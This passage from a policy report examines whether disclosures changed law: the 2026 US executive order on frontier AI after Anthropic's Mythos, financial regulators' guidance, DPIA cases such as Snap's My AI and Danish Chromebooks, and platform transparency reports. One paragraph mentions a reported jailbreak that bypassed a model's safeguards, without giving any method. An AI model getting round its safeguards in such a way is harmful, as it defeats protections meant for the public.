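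The government also wanted a say in who else got the model. On 30 April, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that Vice President JD Vance warned technology executives that such models could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants faster than local governments could respond. The advocacy group Encode quotes Hassett as saying on Fox Business in early May that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release.

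No such approval system followed. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes two factions. Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, saw Mythos as a national security emergency. David Sacks and his allies in venture capital wanted to protect American developers from their own government. Sacks had left his post as the White House's lead AI adviser in March. The compromise was a voluntary scheme, and a leaked draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before release.

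Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned the president that morning, worried that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system. Görgen reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

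He signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the final text is nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The government's maximum period of early access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce gained a consulting role. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the shorter period to lobbying, based on press reports. As with California's September amendments, the clearest change between versions went in the direction industry wanted.

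### What the order requires, and what it rules out

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals first with the government's own defences. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian federal networks and to help local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Participation by companies is voluntary.

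Section 3 covers new models. Within 60 days, several departments had to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and fix the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
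- It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore run before the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The only new pressure on private parties is on people who use AI to break into computers, because the Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting them under existing law. Görgen finds it striking that users who misuse a model face criminal liability while its maker's cooperation is optional.

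The order goes further than the state laws in one respect, because it defines its category by what a model can do in a test rather than by the computing power used to train it. One would expect such a rule from officials who had taken Anthropic's findings seriously. But the order does not require developers to file system cards or officials to read them, and the government examines the model itself rather than relying on developers' reports.

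Later influence is also harder to trace, because the NSA's tests are secret and, as Görgen points out, the intelligence agencies' evaluations are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A finding that a company shares with the NSA might change the threshold without anyone outside knowing.

### Which disclosure reached the officials?

The order mentions neither Anthropic nor Mythos. Its only stated reason is that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", so evidence of what prompted it has to come from officials' surrounding statements.

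Officials' remarks were about the model. Hassett spoke of cyber risks, Vance of attacks on hospitals and banks, and the White House, after the meeting with Amodei, of "the challenges associated with scaling this technology". None of them referred to the system card in these remarks. Bessent and Powell also met the bankers on the day Anthropic published the card, so they could hardly have read its more than 240 pages before arranging the meeting. The private briefings are a much better explanation for that first reaction.

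Direct access also mattered, because an agency that can run a model against its own networks has less need for the developer's account of it. Anthropic wrote in the card that government organisations were among the outside groups that had tested the model, but did not name them. After the launch, officials mainly asked for wider access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) describes the administration as seeking it at the time of the April meeting.

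The public announcement probably influenced people who had not been briefed. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, calls Anthropic's statement that the model was too powerful for general release "a wake-up call for many in government". A refusal to sell a product is easier to understand than a benchmark score, and harder to dismiss because it costs the company money. Press coverage then spread the story. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) includes a link to a World Economic Forum article about Mythos.

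On the scale used for the state laws, the system card gets the lowest grade for the executive order, "no trace". Anthropic's disclosures taken together seem to merit the third grade, "cited as a reason", because officials gave the model's abilities as a reason for acting and first learned of those abilities from Anthropic. However, the citations are in interviews and leaks, not in the order. The disclosures can't get the fourth grade because both known drafts came after April.

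So the order would probably read the same without the card, but it would at least have come later without the briefings and the announcement. The delay might have been short, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similar leap in hacking ability and AISI evaluated it that same April. CAISI, which had carried out 40 pre-release evaluations of models by Görgen's count, might also have raised the alarm.

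### The Commerce Department and another company's warning

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successors to Mythos Preview. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers' access to both models.

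This time the warning seems to have come from outside the company. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. Anthropic replied that models already on sale posed the same risk, and that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

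According to Chatham House, Anthropic announced on 26 June that it could release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, the department lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on general sale by 1 July. The directive applied to two products of one company, so it was not a rule in the sense used here. It was still the most forceful federal action in the episode, and it followed a private complaint about a weakness in the safeguards. The June order did not prevent the directive, because its disclaimer about licensing covers only what section 3 authorises and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact.

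### The cryptography notifications

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects communications and payments. According to a New York Times story that Digg summarised in December 2026, the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

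The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, says that the companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. It announces no pause, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

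The notifications clearly reached officials who understood them. If the Times is right, those officials tried to act, but they asked two companies for a favour rather than making a rule. Keeping such findings confidential is reasonable because publishing a weakness before anyone can repair it would help attackers. But Congress and other regulators cannot revise rules in response to findings they have not seen.

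### What financial regulators cited

Banking and cybersecurity authorities in several countries issued guidance from April onward. Singapore was first. Its Cyber Security Agency published an advisory on 15 April about what frontier models could "reportedly" do (Singapore Law Watch, *Cybersecurity alert in S'pore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model*). Fintech News Singapore notes that the advisory did not name Mythos. The Monetary Authority of Singapore followed two days later with an advisory to financial institutions. Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats* (2026), a consultancy's summary, attributes this second advisory to the launch of Mythos and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work.

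A regulator's formal documents can leave out details it has given elsewhere, as happened in Hong Kong. In April the Hong Kong Monetary Authority named Mythos as an example of the threats it was watching and said it would soon introduce a new framework, according to *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks* (Murdoch and Ngui, 2026). Its circular of 2 June, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (Hong Kong Monetary Authority, 2026), credits only "several A.I. firms and research institutes". The circular also announced a task force and a new framework for testing how well banks recover from a successful attack.

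In Britain, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement in May. They warned that current models are already better at hacking than a skilled practitioner, but named no model or company and wrote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". The New York Department of Financial Services sent two letters the same month. Neither adds a legal requirement, according to Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The law firm thinks Mythos probably prompted one of them, an advisory on frontier models, and cites the Glasswing announcement as its source on the model's abilities.

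*Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), written to a parliamentary committee in July, is the best evidence of what a regulator relied on. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, dates the Bank's work on the subject from the release of Mythos, but his footnote on the leap in hacking ability cites AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5. He also cites Anthropic for the 23,019 possible flaws that it "claimed to have identified" in open-source software by 22 May, a number that comes from a later web page and not from the system card.

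| Authority | Date (2026) | What it issued | Basis for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | 15 April | Advisory | What models can "reportedly" do |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | 17 April | Advisory to financial institutions | Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber, in a consultancy's summary |
| UK Treasury, Bank of England and FCA | 15 May | Joint statement with no new expectations | Frontier models in general |
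| New York Department of Financial Services | 21 May | Two letters with no new requirements | Probably Mythos, in a law firm's view |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | 2 June | Circular, task force and testing framework | Unnamed AI firms and research institutes |
| Bank of England | 9 July | Letter to Parliament | AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's count of flaws |

CMS's *AI and cyber risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed, at Bailey's request, to privately brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, on weaknesses that Mythos had found. In June the board published draft guidance whose section on cyber risk includes, in Bailey's words, "initial lessons learnt from recent developments in frontier AI". The briefing may well have influenced the draft, but Bailey does not say so. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model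 triggers global cyber risk review* links the regulators' interest to AISI's evaluation instead.

EU authorities were less able to form their own view. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos only in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the Commerce directive ended that access within days.

Much of this guidance is about firms doing familiar things faster, such as repairing flaws and testing backups. More demanding changes may follow. Singapore's central bank and its banking association announced a joint task force in July (MAS and ABS, 2026), and Bailey wrote that the Bank of England was considering whether some critical systems should have to meet a higher recovery standard.

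### Did Anthropic's alarm produce improvised rules?

Some critics blame Anthropic for the turmoil in Washington. Sacks had already accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was scaring officials into making rules that would benefit it. After the June directive, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and said that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had heightened political tensions, but he also condemned the directive as a serious escalation of government control.

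The charge of fearmongering is hard to sustain for Mythos, because AISI tested the model and confirmed a large advance, and Anthropic had disclosed the model's failures along with its successes. The directive is also poor evidence that Anthropic got the rules it wanted. Two days before it arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The government instead ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, apparently at another company's prompting. Still, Anthropic had reason to expect that a government it had alarmed might act clumsily.

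It is much harder to dispute that the policy was improvised. In under three months the administration blocked wider access to one model, drafted an order, dropped it, signed a weaker version, suspended two more models and then restored them. The 2023 order, which the administration had revoked, included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results, as Just Security points out. That would have been a rough mechanism for routing test results to the government, and the administration had nothing comparable when Mythos appeared.

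A critic of the signed order, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, objected that if the threshold is classified, most researchers at the companies will not know whether it covers the model they are training. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, however, welcomed the shorter access period and the decision not to create a licensing system.

Frazier and Rozenshtein blamed improvisation on those who had stopped the order in May. They argued that without a settled process, the White House would respond to the next scare with whatever it could put together under pressure, and would probably overreach. The Commerce directive came 17 days after they published this. Trump had signed the order by then, but the voluntary framework was not due until August, so their prediction holds up fairly well. They concluded that any stability would have to come from Congress. Members have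 since proposed several bills on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December.

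## Do data protection impact assessments change guidance or law?

Since 2018, European data protection law has had a standing procedure for sending an organisation's own account of its risks to a public authority, which must respond by a deadline. Washington had no such procedure when Mythos appeared. Articles 35 and 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, set out the procedure, and the UK kept almost the same text after it left the EU. Most data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) never leave the organisation that wrote them, even though this is the arrangement one would most expect to turn disclosures into better rules. Authorities also seem to have learned at least as much from missing or careless DPIAs as from good ones.

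### What Articles 35 and 36 require

Article 35 applies when processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it involves new technologies. The article gives three examples: automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects on people, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National authorities publish lists of further cases.

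The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a chatbot, this may be the company that offers it to the public, even if another company developed the model.

Article 35(7) requires a DPIA to include at least a description of the processing, an assessment of its necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks, and the measures to address them. The UK regulator, the ICO, checks these four parts one by one in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) on a Snap chatbot.

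Article 35 of the GDPR does not require the controller to send the impact assessment to anyone. The regulation makes organisations responsible for their own compliance and leaves authorities to check it when they see a reason to.

Under the exception in Article 36, a controller must consult the authority before it starts processing if the DPIA shows that the processing would be high-risk without safeguards. In practice, regulators apply this test to the risk that remains after safeguards, although its literal wording covers the risk before them. The controller itself rates the remaining risk, and it can launch without waiting for the regulator if it writes "medium" rather than "high".

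The authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the processing would break the law, and it can take six more if the case is complex. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

A less well-known part of Article 36 requires governments to consult the data protection authority while they prepare laws that involve personal data, as the commentary *Article 36 prior consultation* explains. This gives the authority a regular chance to tell legislators anything it has learned from DPIAs. But Article 36 does not require the authority to draw on DPIAs when it comments on a bill, or to study them as a group.

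### How often prior consultation happens

Requests for prior consultation are rare in most countries. In October 2020, more than two years after the GDPR took effect, *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020) reported figures from national authorities. Finland had received 90 requests, Croatia 35, Sweden 30, the UK 10, Latvia and Iceland five each, and Germany, the largest economy in the group, one. Poland's authority had not given advice in any case. The first request it received, in October 2018, failed on formalities such as an incorrect power of attorney, and several later letters were ordinary legal questions mislabelled as requests.

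These figures are old and cover only the authorities that replied, but the spread is too wide for differences in risk to explain, since Finnish organisations were surely not 90 times as likely as German ones to plan something dangerous. Osiej and Czarnecki suspect that many organisations assess their risks too superficially to notice when they should consult. They also report from their own practice in Poland that managers fear drawing the attention of an authority that has begun to issue fines. The number of fines in each country loosely fits this second explanation. Finland had issued five and Germany 26, but the UK had issued only three and still received few requests for consultation. Osiej and Czarnecki concede that they have too little data to show cause and effect.

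An authority that receives one prior consultation request in two years cannot learn much about a technology from that process. It has to learn about DPIAs another way, usually through an investigation.

### Snap's five assessments of one chatbot

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. On 27 February it launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers. All UK users had it by 19 April. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), and before the wider launch more than a third of My AI's daily users there were aged 13 to 17. Prior consultation with the ICO could have taken longer than Snap had spent on the whole project.

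Snap dated its first DPIA three days before the launch. In it, the company rated the risk to teenagers as "high", recorded that the risk was still high after safeguards, and marked it "accepted". On its face, this entry required Snap to consult the regulator. Snap did not do so, and it kept the entry in three more versions.

Snap asked the ICO for a meeting in March, but the meeting took place the day after My AI reached all UK users. When officials then asked informally for the DPIA, Snap called it a "live document" and said the company "was not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO issued a formal demand on 19 May, received redacted copies, objected, and had the full text of all four versions by 5 June. In October it provisionally found that Snap had breached both articles. It proposed to order the company to stop using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had written an adequate assessment.

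Snap sent a fifth DPIA in November. The earlier ones had given one-word ratings without reasons, but the new one described seven risks, explained each rating, listed alternatives that Snap had considered and rejected, and went through all 15 principles of the ICO's code on children's data. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without issuing an order. It made no finding on whether Snap's wider use of personal data for the chatbot was lawful.

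A senior executive stated that Snap had judged the risk to be medium and that someone had wrongly recorded it as "high". The ICO accepted this, though it remarked that the error had been repeated four times in a process Snap called rigorous. The duty to consult under Article 36 depended on that one word in a table, and Snap was able to correct it afterwards. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the article will bring risky products to a regulator's attention.

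Snap did change the product. In its early DPIAs, Snap relied on a notice telling new users not to share sensitive information with My AI, but it removed that instruction during 2023 without giving a reason in the DPIA. It issued a revised notice in December and later let parents switch off My AI on a teenager's account.

An effect on guidance is harder to find. *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) calls the case "a warning shot for industry" and mentions the ICO's consultations on generative AI, but does not connect the two. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* promises to update existing guidance. It cites eight questions the ICO put to developers on 3 April 2023, more than seven weeks before the ICO obtained any version of Snap's DPIA. On the available evidence this is a "no trace" case, although a regulator may learn from a confidential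 file without citing it. The ICO's existing guidance on DPIAs clearly influenced Snap's DPIA, because the ICO judged each version against that guidance and Snap rewrote the document until it complied.

### The Dutch government assesses its suppliers

The Dutch government, a large customer of Microsoft and Google, used DPIAs differently, to assess the companies' products. It had to assess them because a customer that decides how to use personal data is a controller. It hired outside investigators to do the assessments and published the results.

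In November 2018 the Ministry of Justice and Security released a DPIA of Microsoft Office by the consultancy Privacy Company. The investigators examined the diagnostic data that Office sent to Microsoft as people used programs such as Word and Outlook. They found that Microsoft was collecting this data on a large scale, covering more than 20,000 types of event, without properly informing users. Microsoft changed its software and agreed a new contract with the ministry in 2019. That November it announced plans to extend similar terms to its commercial customers worldwide.

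Google responded more slowly. DPIAs of its Workspace office software found high risks that the company had not removed. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using Workspace before the new school year unless Google dealt with those risks. Google agreed to new terms that July.

More recently, SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, applied the method to generative AI. In December 2024 it published a DPIA of Microsoft 365 Copilot that listed four high risks, and it advised its members not to use the assistant for the time being. By September 2025, after Microsoft made changes, SURF had lowered its rating to two medium risks and several low ones.

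These are the clearest examples in Europe of a DPIA's contents changing something outside the organisation that commissioned it. They mostly changed software and contracts, which do not count as rules. The nearest thing to a changed rule was a set of recommendations for EU institutions buying such products, published in July 2020 by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees those institutions. The EDPS had opened an investigation into their Microsoft contracts in April 2019 and had pointed to the terms the Dutch ministry won as evidence that better ones were possible. This is a reasonable case for the third grade, "cited as a reason".

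The Dutch government had two advantages over a regulator reading Snap's DPIA. Its investigators measured the data traffic themselves instead of relying on the supplier's description, and it could threaten to take a very large contract elsewhere.

### Google Chromebooks in Danish schools

The Danish case comes closest to an assessment leading to legislation, and it began with a complaint. According to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids data on school laptops* (2024), a father found in 2019 that his eight-year-old son's name and school were visible on YouTube after a friend had borrowed the boy's school laptop and posted a message. The laptop was a Chromebook, which runs Google's software, and the school belonged to the municipality of Helsingør.

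The Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, first criticised Helsingør municipality for never assessing the risks to pupils. Kommunen's opinion article *Chromebooks skal kommuner tilbage til kridt og tavle* recounts that Datatilsynet ordered the municipality to make an assessment, then relied on that documentation to find several breaches of the GDPR. In July 2022, Datatilsynet banned Helsingør from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Google Workspace.

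The authority soon suspended the ban and, by October, had given the same four orders to Helsingør and 52 other municipalities. Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024) reproduces the orders, which required the municipalities to amend their contracts, map where pupils' data went, update their DPIAs and submit a timetable for fixing whatever was still unlawful. If an updated DPIA showed further high risks that a municipality could not reduce, it had to consult the authority under Article 36.

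KL, the association of Danish municipalities, did the mapping with Google's help and submitted it with 32 annexes in June 2023. The mapping gave the authority information it could hardly have got from a form. It showed that Google was acting as a controller in its own right for all personal data in the Chromebook operating system and the Chrome browser. No agreement between Google and the municipalities covered either product. Instead, the operating system was subject to Google's general terms of service, which were between Google and the pupil, together with the pupil's parents.

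In January 2024 Datatilsynet concluded that Danish law on schools allowed municipalities to give Google pupils' data for providing the services and keeping them secure. The law did not allow them to share the data for improving Google's products, measuring the performance of the operating system and browser, or developing new features. The authority suggested three ways to comply: the municipalities could stop sending data for those purposes, Google could stop using it for them, or the Danish parliament could create a clear legal basis.

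An authority had examined a detailed account of a technology company's data use and told the legislature that a new law was one solution. The municipalities then asked for that law. Damm and Vendelbo (2024) complained in KL's April letter to three ministers, *Opfølgning vedr. retsgrundlag for videregivelse af data*, that the government had not answered a first request in February. They warned that schools might have to plan a year without digital teaching materials and that exams might become impossible in their current form. They also argued that the problem extended beyond schools and Google.

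A contract between KL and Google removed the pressure. They announced it in June, and the authority accepted that the municipalities no longer passed on data for purposes without a legal basis, according to DK Nyt's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* (2024). In September a member of parliament asked the minister for digital affairs whether such contracts could work for other systems, like Microsoft 365. Stage (2024), in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF) stillet den 11. september 2024*, replied in October that the government had begun an internal analysis of how to apply the authority's three solutions more widely, but she did not mention a bill.

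Guidance did change at European level. The Danish authority was unsure how thoroughly the municipalities had to document the chain of subcontractors that handle data for Google, so it asked the EDPB. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), which names the Danish request as its origin. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPB opinion 22/2024 on obligations following from the reliance on processors* (2024) summarises the opinion as requiring controllers to have the identity of every such subcontractor readily available at all times. This applies to organisations across the EU that use cloud services, not just to the Danish municipalities.

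The authority then used the opinion to return to the original dispute. In January 2026 it issued serious criticism of 51 municipalities, focusing particularly on Google's subcontractors outside the EU (Goldschmieding 2026, *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*). The authority added that the municipalities could have avoided the whole affair by making the usual assessments before they bought the product.

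The EDPB would probably not have issued this opinion, at least in 2024, without the Chromebook case. It is less certain that a DPIA prompted it. The father's complaint started the case, and the authority's orders produced the documents. The question about subcontractors presumably became pressing because officials had those documents, but the published summary of the opinion cites only the Danish request and no particular assessment.

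### Facial recognition in South Wales

Courts can also judge a DPIA. From 2017, South Wales Police tested live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned in Cardiff, sued the force with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in August 2020.

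One of the three was the DPIA. Police work falls under section 64 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which closely resembles Article 35. In its assessment, the force had discussed the right to privacy and concluded that its use of the cameras was compatible with that right. The judges disagreed because no rule settled whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could place the cameras, which left too much to individual officers. The force had therefore misjudged the risks to people's rights and proposed nothing to address this gap, so the DPIA failed as well.

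The judges found the gap in the rules before turning to the DPIA, which was deficient because it did not identify that gap. This order matters for anyone who wants to credit the DPIA with what followed.

The third successful ground concerned equality law. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias, and the manufacturer had refused to reveal what was in the training data, citing commercial confidentiality. When a supplier withholds such information, the controller cannot include it in a DPIA.

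National rules changed within two years of the judgment. The Home Office revised the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice to take account of it, with effect from January 2022. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers in England and Wales, published national guidance on live facial recognition that covers watchlists and locations. The new texts address the two questions the judges had raised, which meets the fourth grade, "text demonstrably altered". But the changes can be traced to the judgment, and they would probably have been much the same if Bridges had won only on the other two grounds. Legislation has taken longer, and the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for the technology only in December 2025.

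### Learning from a DPIA and learning from its absence

An authority can learn from a DPIA how a technology works and whom it might harm, which might help improve a rule about the technology. If the authority instead learns that an organisation wrote the assessment badly or never wrote it, the result is mostly better instructions for writing assessments.

| Case | What officials or judges learned from | Product or practice | Contract | Guidance | Statute |
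|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap's My AI | A poor DPIA, then a better one | User notice and parental controls changed | No known change | No trace | No known change |
| Dutch DPIAs of Microsoft and Google | The contents | Data collection changed | New terms, which Microsoft extended worldwide | EDPS recommendations to EU institutions | No known change |
| Danish Chromebooks | A missing DPIA, then the contents of the documents that replaced it | Data flows changed | New terms with Google | EDPB Opinion 22/2024 | Municipalities asked for one; no bill followed by October 2024 |
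| South Wales Police | A deficient DPIA, among other failings | New limits on the use of cameras | Not at issue | Revised national code and police guidance | Consultation opened in December 2025 |

The contents of DPIAs mattered most in the Netherlands and Denmark. In both countries a public body had compelled or paid someone to find out what the supplier's software did, and the resulting documents were far more detailed than a company's routine DPIA. A regulator that waits for organisations to report a high risk under Article 36 will seldom see documents this detailed.

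An authority can still learn from missing assessments if it looks at enough of them. In 2025, Norway's data protection authority, also called Datatilsynet, inspected schools' use of digital learning tools in 50 municipalities. It found that they were adopting hundreds of tools without assessing them well enough. The authority writes in its annual report that it turns its inspection findings into guidance for others in the same field, which is a clear form of regulatory learning. But the lesson here was about municipalities, several of which wanted more central coordination, and had little to do with what the tools did to children's data.

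Comparing answers from several companies can produce a more specific standard. In a Danish inspection that Goldschmieding also describes, five school photographers told the authority how long they kept pictures of pupils so that parents could reorder them. Four kept them for one to three years and the fifth for ten. The authority saw no real business need to keep them beyond two to three years and asked one company to shorten its period. It described two to three years as a benchmark, which companies could depart from if they documented why. The stakes were small and the documents were not DPIAs, but the authority could see that ten years was unusual only because it had asked all five companies the same question.

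### The common template and the reform of DPIA lists

DPIAs have been hard to compare because each organisation could choose its own format and each country had its own list of processing that requires one, but the EU is changing both.

The EDPB adopted a common template on 10 March 2026 and consulted the public on it until 9 June. The EDPB says national authorities will then take steps to adopt it, either as their only standard or as a "meta-template" with which national versions must agree. CADE's *The European Data Protection Board introduces template* (2026) notes that organisations do not have to use it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template* (2026) reports that the form ends with a formal decision to approve the processing, approve it with conditions, reject it or refer it to the authority. This last step may help slightly with prior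 consultation, since a manager who decided against referral would have to record that decision in writing. It would not have led Snap to consult the authority if Snap truly believed that the risk was medium.

The second change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the EDPB would draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not require a DPIA, along with a template and a method. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS welcomed this but objected that the EDPB should approve the lists and templates as well as prepare them, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. Member states were still negotiating in late May 2026, when the Council presidency circulated another compromise text (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation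 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

The EDPB recommends its template as a way to capture the necessary information accurately and save time, and the Omnibus is meant to simplify the law and make it uniform. Neither published argument rests on what authorities have learned from eight years of DPIAs, although a list of processing that needs no assessment ought to rest on evidence that past assessments of such processing found little. The template's drafters work for authorities that have seen many DPIAs, so their experience may well have influenced it. But no available record connects a field in the template or an entry on the proposed lists with anything an organisation reported in a DPIA, so the reforms get the grade "no trace".

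The template may matter more later. If most large organisations describe their risks under the same headings, an authority could compare 50 chatbot DPIAs, as the Danish authority compared five photographers. But someone would first have to collect the DPIAs, and neither reform is designed to do that.

### Should organisations have to publish their DPIAs?

Making DPIAs public is one answer to the problem of collection, and Canada already does this with its federal departments' algorithmic impact assessments. In the EU, the authorities' joint 2017 guidelines only encourage controllers to consider publishing at least a summary.

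Publishing these assessments would save a good deal of duplicated work. More than 50 Danish municipalities needed the same facts about the same Google products, and Datatilsynet told them they had much to gain from doing the assessments jointly. Statens It, Denmark's state IT agency, has since published its *DPIA for Microsoft 365 E5* (2026), which other government bodies can use as a basis for their own.

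Publishing DPIAs would also let outsiders check them against the product. Snap stated in its early DPIAs that a notice warned users against sharing sensitive information, and it kept that claim in the third version around the time the warning disappeared from the app. Users could have noticed the discrepancy if the DPIA had been public, but instead it took a formal investigation to find it.

The main objection to publishing DPIAs is that people write less honestly when outsiders will read the result. A DPIA is useful inside a company if engineers and lawyers can record that a feature might harm children before anyone has decided what to do about it. If journalists, competitors and claimants' lawyers were going to read that record, someone would probably soften it. The way organisations treat regulators, a much smaller audience, gives this some support. Polish managers avoided prior consultation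 because they feared fines. Snap redacted links to its internal reviews before sending its DPIAs to the ICO, saying that a submission to a different regulator had recently exposed its data.

The objection is serious, but it depends on confidential DPIAs being candid, and Snap's were mostly perfunctory. The company wrote a thorough one only after the ICO threatened to stop the product. The Dutch reports were blunt even though their writers knew the public would read them. The writers were working for a customer, which had good reason to expose the supplier's faults. Candour is most at risk when a company assesses its own product, as AI developers usually do.

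Publishing a summary and giving the authority the full text would protect some of that candour. The ICO's published decision on Snap is a rough model, since it includes the disputed risk ratings but blacks out user numbers and some technical details. But the ICO chose what to include. Snap would probably have left out the word "high" and described the safeguards if it had written its own summary in February 2023.

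## Have platform transparency reports changed the law on platforms?

Internet companies have published transparency reports since 2010, whereas most data protection impact assessments stay in company files. Three sets of rules have since developed around these reports: American rules on surveillance orders, a German law on illegal posts, and the EU's Digital Services Act. If publishing such reports leads to better rules, sixteen years should be enough time to see the effect.

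### Counting government requests

In April 2010 Google put a map online showing how often each government had asked it to hand over user data or remove content in the second half of 2009. Brazil made the most requests for data, with 3,663, just ahead of the United States with 3,580. Google showed a question mark for China because Chinese officials treat their censorship demands as state secrets.

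The American figure was incomplete too. Companies could not disclose orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs spying for national security, and they were largely barred from discussing national security letters, which let the FBI demand customer records without a judge's approval. In March 2013 the government let Google publish the number of letters, but only as a range such as "0–999".

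Three months later, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA. One was a secret order that made Verizon hand over records of its customers' phone calls. Others described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. The companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers and wanted to publish figures to show how few accounts were involved. Google asked the FISA court to rule that the First Amendment protected its right to publish them, and Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn brought similar cases.

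The Justice Department settled in January 2014 and let companies report FISA orders and national security letters separately in bands of 1,000, or together in bands of 250. Google then disclosed that FISA orders for the content of communications had covered between 9,000 and 9,999 accounts in the first half of 2013.

Congress put a version of this deal into the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. The Act lets companies report the number of national security requests they receive in bands of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100. Companies that choose narrower bands must give a less detailed breakdown, and those that choose bands of 100 can report no more than once a year. Twitter had sued for the right to publish exact numbers, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

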